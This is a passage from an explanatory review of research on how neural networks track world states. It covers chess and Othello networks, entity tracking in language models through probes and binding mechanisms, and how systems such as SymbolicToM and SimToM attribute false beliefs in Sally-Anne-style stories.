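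In the most recent challenge, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks and tried to make them play illegal moves. The opponent in each game always played legally and succeeded if the network made even one illegal move. One network was trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games. An opponent that chose the moves this network rated most probable succeeded in 17% of games, and one that moved at random succeeded in 67%. An opponent that chose whichever move gave the highest probability to an illegal reply succeeded in 97%. All 24 networks made such errors. Training a network to report the board as well as the next move barely helped, and the same attack succeeded in 98% of games.

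Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that chose moves to make a board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, this opponent should have caused more illegal moves. Against the same network, it caused an illegal move in only 54% of games, less often than random play did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the board recovered by the probe has no causal role.

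This seems to contradict the results of Karvonen's edits because the two studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the network's last layer, where its move is almost determined and it has little further use for a representation of the board. In Karvonen's smaller network, deleting a piece from the representation in a middle layer alone made 85.5% of moves legal on the edited board. Deleting it in the last layer alone gave 42.5%, hardly better than the 41.0% with no edit. The illegal moves don't depend on any probe, and they show that a network can use a board representation that is right almost all the time and still fail on positions chosen to expose its errors.

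### From games to text

Language models have the same basic design and training objective as these networks, so it is plausible that they too form records of hidden facts without anyone labelling them. The contrast between training on random games and on championship games is less encouraging, because a novel is more like a championship game. People write for a reason and leave out most of what could have happened. Language models see vastly more data than the championship network did, but predicting much of it may never require the distinctions that a coherent world model would need.

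Tracking also helps much more in predicting game moves than in predicting text, because every move depends on the board. Othello-GPT could use all its parameters to track 64 squares with three possible contents each. A language model has to track people and objects that appear without warning, and changes that the text only implies. Karvonen similarly notes that chess lacks the complexity and ambiguity of natural language.

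For belief attribution, the most important difference between the Sally-Anne test and board games like chess or Othello is that Sally is out of the room when the object is moved, whereas both players see every move. One record of the board therefore describes both the position and what each player can know about it, so a network could predict such games perfectly without separating what is true from what a player believes. A version of chess in which players couldn't see each other's pieces would be a closer test, because predicting a player's moves would depend on where that player thought the hidden pieces were.

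## How language models track entities in text

Researchers can test language models much as they test board-game networks if they write texts in which every event has a definite result. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) did this with BART and T5, two language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

Li and colleagues used two kinds of text. An Alchemy text lists the coloured liquid in each of several beakers, then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. A TextWorld text is the transcript of a simple adventure game in which a player takes actions such as opening chests and picking up keys. Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models to continue these texts, then froze the models and trained linear probes to predict facts such as "the second beaker has 2 green" or "the chest is open".

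The choice of facts reflects an idea from dynamic semantics, a linguistic approach in which each sentence changes the set of situations that the text leaves possible. Linguists call this set the text's information state. "The only thing in the chest is an old key" rules out every situation in which the chest also holds an apple, although the sentence doesn't mention apples. It leaves open whether someone has eaten the apple. Sentences can also introduce discourse referents, the people and things that later sentences can refer back to. "Arthur owns a dog" introduces one, so the text can continue "It has a red collar". After "Arthur doesn't own a dog", the same continuation would be odd. In many theories, a listener keeps a mental file on each referent and updates it as the text goes on.

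Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on such pairs. The models usually gave a sentence about the dog relatively more probability if the text had introduced a dog. Their preferences became unsystematic when a text mentioned two candidates, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat". They also performed at chance in distinguishing "I know that Michael baked a cake" from "I doubt that Michael baked a cake", although people's judgements were also less clear for this pair.

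Li and colleagues' probes had mixed success. On Alchemy, the probe for T5 was entirely correct for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for assuming that no beaker had changed. On TextWorld, it recovered the complete state of the game 53.8% of the time, compared with 11.3% for an untrained network. Most of this accuracy came from pretraining on ordinary text. T5 reached 38.9% without any extra training on TextWorld, whereas a network trained only on TextWorld reached 14.4%. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Kim and Schuster later found that trivial cases accounted for most of the probes' accuracy.

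Li and colleagues found better evidence by editing T5's activations. They wrote pairs of texts that began with the same beakers. The first text ended with an instruction to drain beaker 1, and the second with an instruction to drain beaker 2. In the activations for the first text, they replaced the part for the description of beaker 2 with the same part from the second text. The mixture should represent a scene in which both beakers are empty, which neither text describes. Given the mixture, T5 wrote instructions that made sense with both beakers empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed versions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show whether errors in the representation cause the model's errors in writing.

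Unlike most current language models, BART and T5 have an encoder, which processes the whole input before the model writes anything and lets information flow in both directions. The representation of "the second beaker has 2 green" can therefore reflect a later instruction to drain that beaker. Li and colleagues found the current contents of a beaker mainly in the representation of its opening description. In a model where information flows only forwards, later text cannot change the representation of an earlier description.

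### From failure to better-than-human scores

The boxes task let researchers distinguish tracking from copying. When Kim and Schuster introduced it, models trained on text alone failed, including one with 175 billion parameters, and only GPT-3.5 had some success. Kim and Schuster suspected that GPT-3.5 did better because its training data included computer code. A program may set a variable to 3, add 1 to it and print it several lines later, so predicting the output requires knowing the variable's current value. Predicting ordinary prose requires such exact tracking less often.

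*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* tested this suspicion by comparing models with versions of them that had been trained further on code. Each model was given two worked examples and had to state the contents of all seven boxes. The code-trained versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek were consistently more accurate than the originals on boxes affected by at least one operation. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma. The best model, a version of Code Llama 70B trained further to follow instructions, got only 64.9% of the affected boxes right.

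Separating the scores by number of operations matters because an overall score can overstate how well a model tracks changes. The original Llama 7B scored 28.7% overall, but it was right on 97.9% of boxes that no operation affected and on only 4.3% of the others, so it had almost no ability to track changes.

Further training on mathematics helped little. Llemma 34B, a version of Code Llama trained further on mathematical text, scored 47.9% on affected boxes, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama. This doesn't establish that code is better than mathematics for teaching entity tracking, because some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets and had a different format.

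Researchers got different results when they used stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, from August 2026, describes short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between places such as a drawer and a bag. In one version of the test, 48 people chose between two answers, and the language models scored by giving the correct continuation a higher probability than the incorrect one. For example, after a story in which Emma moves a wallet from the bag to the box, "Later, Emma picked up the wallet from the box" should be more probable than the same sentence ending in "the bag".

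People were right 79.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 89.0% on the simplest stories to 76.0% on the most complex ones they saw. The drop depended on the number of things to track rather than on how recently the story had mentioned the object. Among the Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters, barely above chance, to 89.6% with 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter model reached human level. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no errors. Replacing the objects with invented words or with unlikely objects, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not guessing based on where objects are usually found.

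The result overturns the earlier impression that only large, code-trained models can track entities. It doesn't settle whether training on code is necessary, because Pythia's training data included some code. The comparison with people also needs care, because participants had up to 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer, whereas a transformer can attend to every word as it answers.

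The stories may also require less tracking than they seem to. In the paper's printed examples, the last sentence to mention an object also gives its final location, so a model could answer every question by finding that sentence and copying the place, without following any earlier move. Listing the contents of a box is harder because the answer may depend on several sentences that add or remove objects. Both tests measure entity tracking as researchers usually define it, but models could score well on either one by using very different mechanisms.

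### Linking an object to its box

Before a model can track changes, it has to pair each object in a text with the correct box. Researchers call this pairing binding. For the text "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1", a list of the two objects and two boxes would not be enough to determine which object is in which box.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do language models bind entities in context?*, proposed that models attach matching marks, called binding IDs, to the two members of a pair. The marks could be arbitrary, as long as both members carry the same one. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, described an ordering ID, which encodes whether an item came first, second and so on. In the example, the apple and Box 0 would share the code for "first", and the peach and Box 1 the code for "second". Tang and colleagues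 describe these codes as a signal that takes up only a few directions of the residual stream.

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, identified four groups of attention heads that use ordering IDs to retrieve an object. They named the groups A to D, starting from the answer and working backwards. For the text "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1. Box 1 contains the", the steps run as follows:

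1. At the "1" in "the peach is in Box 1", heads in group D, in early layers, collect the ordering ID of the peach.
2. At the "1" in "Box 1 contains the", heads in group C, in middle layers, attend to the earlier "1" and copy the ordering ID from it.
3. At the final "the", heads in group B, also in middle layers, attend to the "1" just before and copy the ordering ID again.
4. Still at the final "the", heads in group A, in later layers, use the ordering ID to attend to the word "peach" and raise its probability.

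In the first three steps, the model carries the position of "peach" in the list rather than the word itself. Tang and colleagues showed this in CodeLlama-13B by copying activations from one text into another. One text begins "The apple is in Box 1, the jade is in Box 2", and the other begins "The cake is in Box 3, the orange is in Box 1". Both end by prompting the model for the contents of Box 1, so the correct answers are "apple" and "orange". When Tang and colleagues copied the middle-layer activations at the final "the" from the orange text into the apple text, the model answered "jade". The jade is in Box 2, but it is second in its list, as the orange is in the other text. Copying the later-layer activations instead produced "orange", because by then the model had replaced the position with the word.

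The model's errors also suggest that it uses codes for order. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues erased the signal that an object exists, at the point where a sentence puts it into a box. When this disrupted the rest of the answer, the model named an object one place away from the correct one in about 80% of the errors. If the codes were arbitrary labels, there would be no reason for errors to fall on neighbouring objects. But order is only part of the mechanism. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that what looks like a single code combines at least three kinds of binding, and that the mix varies with the context.

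Prakash, Shapira and colleagues later called this kind of retrieval a lookback and found it in language models processing stories about belief. The four steps above only retrieve a pairing that the text states, and neither box in the example changes.

### Gathering facts when the question arrives

A language model could update a record of the scene as it reads. If the text says that someone puts a watch into Box 1, the model would add the watch to its record of Box 1 and leave its records of the other six boxes unchanged. By the end of the text, it would have a record of what is in all seven boxes before using the question. Alternatively, it could keep the information about each event at the point where the text describes it, and combine the relevant events only once the question specifies a box.

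Tang and colleagues used "global probes" to look for a running record of all the objects' locations at the final "the" of the question. Each probe predicts which of the seven boxes, if any, holds one particular object. For objects mentioned in the text, accuracy in CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. Local probes, which predict only whether the object is in the queried box, reached nearly 0.9, with chance at about 0.5. The model also distinguished mentioned objects from unmentioned ones, so it retained some information about the rest of the text, but the global probes could not reliably recover which boxes the other objects were in. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

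The model might have built a temporary record of each box's contents earlier and discarded it when the question arrived. To check, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box number in each operation, such as the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1", to read everything that box then contained. In CodeLlama, these probes were right on 88% of mentioned objects, compared with 89% for the local probes at the end of the question. Accuracy is a weak measure here too, because "absent" is usually the right answer. The probes at the operation detected only 29% of the objects that were present, and only 13% of their "present" predictions were correct. At the end of the question, the figures were 63% and 57%. A box's contents are therefore much easier to read once the model has to report them, though the probes still make many errors.

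A third possibility was that, at the final word, the model might apply the operations one after another in successive layers. Early layers would then hold the original contents of Box 1, and later layers would hold the updated contents. Tang and colleagues trained probes for each earlier state of the queried box and found no such progression. Accuracy was lower for the earlier states than for the final state, but it rose in roughly the same layers for all of them. They conclude that the model processes the operations in parallel.

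A linear probe can miss information stored in a different format, as the early work on Othello-GPT illustrates, and a complete account might also be spread across many positions. Tang and colleagues also probed the other words of the question and the full stop after the last operation, but "the" still gave the best results. These results make a hidden running account less likely but do not rule it out.

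The models' poor performance is a more serious limitation. The experiments gave the models only a text to continue, without instructions or examples. CodeLlama then named exactly the right objects in only 12.6% of cases with one operation on the queried box, even after Tang and colleagues excluded empty boxes. Incomplete answers accounted for much of this failure, and the first word of its answer was usually right in simpler texts with a single operation. Llama 3.1 70B answered 28.8% of cases with one operation correctly from the text alone, but 91.3% after two worked examples. The probes therefore describe how the models work under conditions in which they often fail. A model that has seen examples of the task may work differently, and some of the side effects that Tang and colleagues measured in CodeLlama weakened when they added examples.

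### Removing an object from every box

A model can handle an added object with much the same procedure it uses to retrieve one from the opening list. To handle a removed object, it must avoid naming a word it would otherwise retrieve. Tang and colleagues compared the scores that CodeLlama gave to possible answers with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, perhaps because it made clearer what kind of answer should follow. The removed object's score rose less, so the object fell in the ranking, even when the question concerned a box unrelated to the removal.

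This suggests that the model marks the jar as gone from the whole scene. To find this mark, Tang and colleagues trained probes to sort each object-box pair into three classes: never together, together, or separated by a removal. The probes could detect a removal at both the word "jar" and the number "2". They then erased the directions that the probes used. Doing this at the word "jar" in early layers brought the jar back into the answer and left the other objects in place, but doing it at the number "2" had no effect.

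The model therefore relies on the mark at "jar", which Tang and colleagues call a remove tag, and does not use more specific information at "2". Word order may explain why the tag is imprecise. When the model processes "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", it has not yet reached the box number, so the tag cannot include it.

This shortcut causes no errors in the ordinary boxes task because each object appears in only one box. After someone removes the only jar, no box contains one. Tang and colleagues predicted that the shortcut would fail in three situations that the task leaves out, and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows the share of texts in which the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

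| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Same object in two boxes | There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Object returns | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

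The case of the two pills is the fairest test, because the situation is ordinary and a model that kept a list for each box would delete only one of the pills. An instruction to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it is odd, and a human reader might assume that the writer had named the wrong box. The case of the returning peach tests for a different weakness, because the answer depends on which operation came last. The larger model handled this case almost perfectly, so it must have some way to let a later event override an earlier one.

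In CodeLlama, erasing the tag brought back the missing object in 66% of the failures with the hat and 73% with the pills, but only 24% with the peach. Tang and colleagues think the peach is harder because the model must also put the two operations in the right order, and removing a tag cannot fix the order.

These predictions make the account of retrieval more convincing than the probes alone, because they came from studying the model's activations and concerned texts unlike those the researchers had used to find the tag. The suppression of removed objects also appeared in several other model families. It was present in two of the three models tested that had no special training on code, so code training is probably not its cause.

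### How many changes a transformer can follow

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it produces a word. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems that take a fixed number of rounds of parallel computation, however long the input.

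In one example, each sentence of a text describes a new shuffle of five cups, and the question is where a particular cup ends up. The effect of each shuffle on that cup depends on where all the previous shuffles left it. Computer scientists generally believe, though nobody has proved, that a long sequence of shuffles takes more successive rounds of computation to follow than a short one. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the cups through texts of every length. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, showed that the same limit applies to state-space models, which pass a running state from each word to the next.

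The theorem concerns what happens as texts grow without limit. A given transformer may still follow ten shuffles, and extra layers let it follow more. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied transformers trained on problems of this kind. Some learned an efficient method called an associative scan, which combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then the pairs into groups of four, and so on. With n shuffles this takes about log₂ n rounds, so eight shuffles need three rounds rather than eight. These networks build up the result in stages through their layers rather than updating the cups one sentence at a time.

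Tang and colleagues found nothing similar in ordinary language models. They suspect that the boxes texts make it unnecessary, because every operation names the objects it affects. "Move the watch in Box 1 to Box 4" gives the watch's new location, regardless of what happened to it before. To find the watch, a model needs only the last operation that mentions it, and can search for that operation in a single parallel step. "Swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 4" would be like a shuffle of the cups, because it names no object and its effect depends on what the boxes already hold. The probes could also have missed an associative scan, which combines groups of changes and need not pass through each earlier state of a box in order.

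Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit set by the number of layers. If a model lists the contents of the boxes after each operation, it can attend to its latest list and apply one change at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in later work that such steps extend what a transformer can compute. Tang and colleagues suggest that shorter steps also help by reducing the distance over which information has to last. In their experiments, the information at the box number about a removal became harder to read as the number of operations grew. A model that reasons in writing can therefore keep a running account of the scene in the text even if its activations contain none.

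### A record of events

A model can meet the definition of state tracking regardless of when it computes the state. CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 meet it to the extent that they answer correctly, but they seem to do most of the computation after the question arrives. Before then, they seem to store something more like an indexed record of events than a running model of the scene. One entry links the peach to Box 1, and another marks the jar as removed. Tang and colleagues used probes to test whether the entry for one removal includes the removals before it, and the probes performed close to chance.

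In Othello-GPT, by contrast, a representation of the whole board is readable at the latest move. This may be because the networks predict different things. Any square may affect which Othello moves are legal next, so the network needs most of the board at every move. A text about seven boxes may never mention six of them again. A language model can look back at every earlier word, so it loses little by working out a box's contents only when the text asks about them, and it avoids updating facts that are never needed.

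Premise 2, that transformers trained on prediction track the states that shape the text, is therefore true of these models only in a modest sense. They can recover many facts about the current state, but they use shortcuts that fail in predictable ways. Most of the evidence from inside the models comes from tasks about the contents of boxes and from models released in 2023 and 2024. Nobody has yet traced how these models follow the simpler stories that even small models handle well.

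Retrieval also changes how the same mechanism could handle a false belief. If the model kept a running picture of the scene, it would need a separate entry for Sally's belief, which it would leave unchanged when Anne moves the ball. If it instead retrieved from a record of events, it could ignore the move when working out where Sally thinks the ball is and use it when working out where the ball actually is. A tag like the one on the jar could not do this, because it removes the object for every later question, whoever the question is about.

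## Belief as a record of facts kept for each character, and what that leaves out

Under Premise 3, a system can compute a character's belief like any other state, such as the contents of a box. The simplest procedure needs only ordinary fact tracking and a list of who witnessed each event.

### The witness rule

Suppose that event number t in a story puts an object o into a state s. Let W(o, t) be the object's actual state after that event, and B(c, o, t) the state that character c takes it to be in. Then

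W(o, t) = s

B(c, o, t) = s if c witnessed event t

B(c, o, t) = B(c, o, t − 1) if c did not

Objects that the event doesn't affect keep their previous state in every record. For the Sally-Anne story, the rule gives these results for the location of the ball:

| Event | Witnesses | World | Sally | Anne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the ball in the basket | Sally, Anne | basket | basket | basket |
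| Sally leaves the room | Sally, Anne | basket | basket | basket |
| Anne moves the ball to the box | Anne | box | basket | box |
| Sally comes back | Sally, Anne | box | basket | box |

Sally's column shows where she will look for the ball, and the world column shows where the ball is. If Sally had stayed in the room, she would have witnessed the third event and all three columns would end at "box", so the rule also gives the right answer for the control story.

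The last row depends on the box being closed. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) includes similar stories in which all containers are transparent, so a character who comes back into a room learns where everything is. Sally's entry in the last row would then change to "box". The rule therefore needs to cover what characters can see when they arrive, as well as who was present at each event.

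A system can compute the same beliefs without keeping a column for each character. It stores a single list of events and who witnessed each one. To answer a question about Sally, it drops the events she didn't witness and works out the ball's location from the rest. Sally didn't see Anne move the ball, so in this case the answer is the basket. The two methods always agree, because an event that Sally missed doesn't change her column and isn't in the filtered list.

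Filtering would suit the language models that Tang and colleagues studied, which seem to gather the relevant events only when the question arrives.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Characters also have beliefs about what other characters believe, which psychologists call second-order beliefs. The number of separate records can grow quickly as higher orders are added. If we leave out beliefs about one's own beliefs, n characters need n(n − 1)^(k − 1) records of order k, so three characters need three first-order records, six second-order records and twelve third-order records.

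Some stories allow a method that stores less. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) describes a belief graph for stories in which characters leave a room and may move an object before leaving. For each character, the graph stores the one container where that character thinks the object is. When someone leaves, the graph adds a link to that person from everyone still in the room, because those who stay can know what the person who left believes, but that person can't know what they will come to believe. If three characters leave one after another, the graph stores three containers and three links.

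Filtering also makes the stored records unnecessary. To find what John thinks Mary thinks, a system can keep only the events that both of them witnessed. This works for a story that Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer used to test children in 1985, which Nematzadeh and colleagues retell. Mary and John are in a park when an ice-cream man tells them he will stay there. Mary goes home. The man then tells John he is moving to the church, and later tells Mary too. The children had to say where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. John and Mary both know about the church, but the only announcement they heard together was about the park. The filter therefore gives the correct answer, "the park", which children of six and seven could also give.

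Keeping only shared events always gives the same answer for what Anne thinks Sally thinks as for what Sally thinks Anne thinks, which can be wrong. Suppose Anne watches through a keyhole while Sally moves the ball. Both witness the move, so the filter implies that each knows the other knows the new location. But Sally doesn't know that Anne was watching. The list must therefore also include who witnessed whom witnessing the event. Dynamic epistemic logic, a branch of logic that describes how events change what people know and believe, can represent such differences exactly.

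### Systems that keep these records

The witness rule is older than large language models. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020) mentions a robot that had passed a Sally-Anne test using an algorithm for managing beliefs. For systems that answer questions about text, the main difficulty has been working out who witnessed what.

In *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017) avoided this difficulty by supplying the answer. They started with a memory network, a small neural network that stores each sentence of a story separately and learns which ones to consult. Even after training on stories like those in the test, its median accuracy was only about 55%. In one training condition, it seemed to have learned to look for the sentence that mentioned both Sally and a container. This gives the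 right answer when Sally doesn't see the object being moved, but the wrong one when she does.

Grant and colleagues then gave the network a table that marked which sentences each character could observe. The network used the table to make a separate version of the story for each character, plus a complete version, and learned which version to use. With the most varied training data, it was almost always right on both kinds of story.

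The advantage was smaller when Nematzadeh and colleagues put several stories together and asked four kinds of question. The best network with a separate memory for each character answered 91.1% of questions correctly, compared with 82.4% for the best plain network. On questions about where Sally would look after missing a move, their scores were 56.4% and 17.3%. Two networks of other designs, without separate memories, had slightly higher overall scores. A follow-up by Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues, *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, equates success on such questions with recognising which type of task a story belongs to, which a network can do without working out what anyone believes.

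*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymbolicToM, a system that identifies the witnesses to each change itself. It represents the world as a graph in which relations such as "is in" link characters, objects, containers and rooms. When a sentence changes the graph, every character connected to the change counts as a witness. The system also keeps graphs of what each character thinks, and of what each thinks the others think. It updates one of these graphs only if every character whose beliefs it represents witnessed the change.

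To answer "Where does Bob think that Alice will look for the celery?", SymbolicToM selects the graph for what Bob thinks Alice thinks. It then gives a language model only the sentences that graph was built from, with the question "Where is the celery?" The language model doesn't have to track beliefs, because the system has turned the question into one about facts.

On ToMi, a benchmark of Sally-Anne stories written from templates, SymbolicToM raised the average accuracy of one GPT-3 model by 38 percentage points, to 92%. On three sets of stories with altered structures, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 58%, 62% and 97% to 100% on all three. A GPT-3 model trained on ToMi scored 98.5% on the benchmark but between 32% and 68% on the altered sets.

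SimToM, the method in *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023), has the language model do the filtering. The first prompt asks the model which events a character knows about, and the second asks the question with only those events included. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 25.5% to 87.8%, compared with 74.3% when the model reasoned step by step about the whole story. GPT-3.5 answered 96% of false-belief questions correctly when people filtered the stories, compared with 81% when it filtered them itself. Much of its remaining difficulty was therefore in deciding what the character knew.

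A small experiment by Sclar and colleagues illustrates why it can be hard to work out who witnesses an event, because readers use general knowledge to decide. In one story, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard with an object in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. When the object was a hat and the container a box, 80% of people gave the official answer, that Ethan thinks the hat is in the basket. When the object was an apple and the container a pantry, only 20% did, probably because pantries are usually in or near kitchens, where Ethan would have seen the move. Sclar and colleagues point out that SymbolicToM's simpler rule could also go wrong over large distances, because someone in the United States doesn't witness everything that happens there.

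Huang and colleagues, in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, used the idea of belief as a state to measure how difficult a question is. They count how often the relevant state changes, whether that state is the location of an apple or Bob's belief about it. They then add the changes to everything else in the story, at a discount:

complexity = T(relevant state) + τ × (sum of T for all other states)

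Here T is the number of changes, and τ is between 0.05 and 0.2. On average, a ToMi question involves 2.6 relevant changes and 4.3 irrelevant ones. FANToM, a benchmark of conversations between several characters, averages 2.4 relevant changes and 59.4 irrelevant ones. With τ = 0.1, the complexity is about 3.0 for ToMi and 8.4 for FANToM. Models made more errors on the more complex benchmarks, although Huang and colleagues compared only five.

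Asking models to describe the situation and each character's beliefs after each part of a story helps most when there is a lot to record. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it raised the best score on FANToM from 40.3% to 57.9%. It made almost no difference on ToMi, and it lowered the best score from 73.6% to 69.1% on SocialIQa, a test of everyday social reasoning in which almost nothing changes.

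These gains come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so their size is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers still use the methods for comparison. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), for example, tests versions of both SimToM and SymbolicToM, and describes them as making explicit what ordinary prompting leaves implicit.

### Asking models for the whole record

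A correct answer about where Sally will look reveals only one entry in a model's record, if the model keeps one. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) therefore ask models to write out all the relevant beliefs in a story. The benchmark contains 895 short stories and 22,343 statements, each assigned either to a character or to "world", which holds the narrated facts, much like the columns for Sally, Anne and the world.

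OmniToM also extends the record by giving each statement seven labels, including whether it is true, who has access to the information, and how the character came to believe it (for example, through perception, memory, testimony or inference). The statements cover eight types of content, including identity, emotion and desire as well as location.

Models recovered the facts more reliably than the characters' beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score for extracting the statements, 61.6 out of 100. When Bawatneh and colleagues supplied the statements and asked models to label them, the models correctly identified who had access to the information only 56% to 75% of the time. Some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but still attributed knowledge of an event to a character who had been absent.

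The extraction scores call for some caution because one language model wrote the reference statements and another judged whether the answers matched them. Changing the judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points but left the ranking of models much the same. There is also more than one reasonable way to list the beliefs in a story. Cases where a model credits an absent character with knowledge are more informative because they are mistakes on any reasonable list. They are mistakes in applying the witness rule, not in handling the more difficult kinds of belief that OmniToM includes.

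### Registration and belief

Psychologists have also asked how much someone can predict with a simple record, prompted by a puzzle that Butterfill and Apperly describe in their lecture notes, *Joint Action & the Emergence of Mindreading*. In some experiments, one-year-olds seem to anticipate what a person with a false belief about an object's location will do, yet three-year-olds systematically fail the standard false-belief tasks. The puzzle may be smaller than it first seemed, because other researchers have failed to replicate some of the infant experiments.

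Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, ask what someone could represent that would let them track other people's beliefs, within limits, without representing the beliefs themselves. Their proposal starts with an observer who understands that actions have goals, and that people can act on a particular object only if they have encountered it, for example by seeing it. The observer also tracks what Butterfill and Apperly call registration. A person registers an object at a place if they most recently encountered it there. The observer then expects people to act as though objects are where they register them.

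Registration is the witness rule restricted to locations. It is only a relation between a person, an object and the place where the person last encountered it, but tracking it is enough to pass the standard Sally-Anne task. Sally last encountered the ball in the basket, so an observer who tracks registration will expect her to look there.

The Brains Blog's *Symposium on “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind”* describes minimal theory of mind as tracking beliefs without representing propositional attitudes as such. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, hoping or doubting that something is true. Unlike registration, it can be about anything a sentence can express, including things that have never happened. Philosophers disagree about whether minimal theory of mind is a real middle ground between understanding beliefs and merely predicting behaviour.

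Either way, tracking registration is a form of belief attribution, but only for locations. A language model that passes a false-belief task about a moved object may therefore only be tracking registration.

### Beliefs that were never true

Every false belief that the witness rule produces was once true. Sally, for example, believes the ball is still where she last saw it. But many false beliefs were never true, and some true beliefs concern events that the believer didn't witness. The record needs more than a list of witnesses to handle these cases.

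**Two names for one person.** Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly and that her colleague Clark Kent can't, without realising that they are the same man. Facts about him hold under either name, so if Superman is in the building, Clark Kent is too. But replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" in "Lois believes that Superman can fly" makes a true sentence false. Philosophers call a context opaque when replacing a name in it with another name for the same thing can make a true sentence false.

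A record with one entry for each real person cannot represent Lois's belief that Superman can fly and Clark Kent can't, because the same entry would have to contain both "can fly" and "can't fly". Registration has the same limit. Lois's record needs two entries, while the world record needs only one. A system that builds its records from the words of a story might start with an entry for each name, and the harder step would be to merge the two in the world record but not in hers.

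The system must also determine which entry an event changes. If Lois sees a man in glasses lift a car, the entry to update depends on whether she takes him for Clark Kent or for Superman in disguise. The extended record can handle this case if it also notes whom she takes him to be.

**Testimony.** Suppose that Anne tells Sally that the ball is in the box. Sally has witnessed Anne's statement, but not the move, and what she now believes depends on how far she trusts Anne. If Sally previously gave the box a probability of 0.1, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

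0.1h / (0.1h + 0.9f)

where h is how likely Sally thinks Anne would be to say this if it were true, and f how likely if it were false. For illustration:

- If Sally thinks that Anne is usually honest (h = 0.9, f = 0.1), the probability rises to 0.5.
- If she thinks that Anne's statements have nothing to do with the truth (h = f = 0.5), it stays at 0.1.
- If she thinks that Anne usually lies (h = 0.1, f = 0.9), it falls to about 0.01.

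A system can handle this by storing a probability for each possible location instead of a single location, along with how much each character trusts each of the others. It can then update these probabilities as mechanically as it applies the witness rule. Finding the right level of trust is harder, because a story might convey it only through a detail such as a raised eyebrow.

The witness filter leaves out beliefs that a character reaches by inference. Suppose a detective finds mud on the study carpet, learns that only the gardener has been outside, and concludes that the gardener took a missing letter. Nobody saw the theft, so the filter's record for the detective includes the mud but no belief about who took the letter.

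A reader can instead take the clues the detective has and work out what follows from them. Wilf and colleagues based SimToM on a similar idea from cognitive science called simulation theory. According to this theory, people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position and reasoning as they normally would. For a language model, this would mean applying its general reasoning to a restricted set of facts.

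Simulation is less reliable when a character reasons differently. The detective's assistant may have seen the same clues and concluded nothing, or blamed the cook. Inferring what someone thinks can also lead a model to make up details. When Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about everyday situations, the model sometimes made a useful guess about a person's circumstances and sometimes relied on details it had invented.

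Even simple stories can require inference. In one story by Nematzadeh and colleagues, Sally leaves the kitchen while Anne is there and the milk is in the fridge. Anne moves the milk to the pantry and leaves. Sally then comes back and sees the milk in the pantry. A filter that keeps only shared events gives the answer that Sally thinks Anne believes the milk is in the fridge. But a reader would probably expect Sally to guess that Anne moved it.

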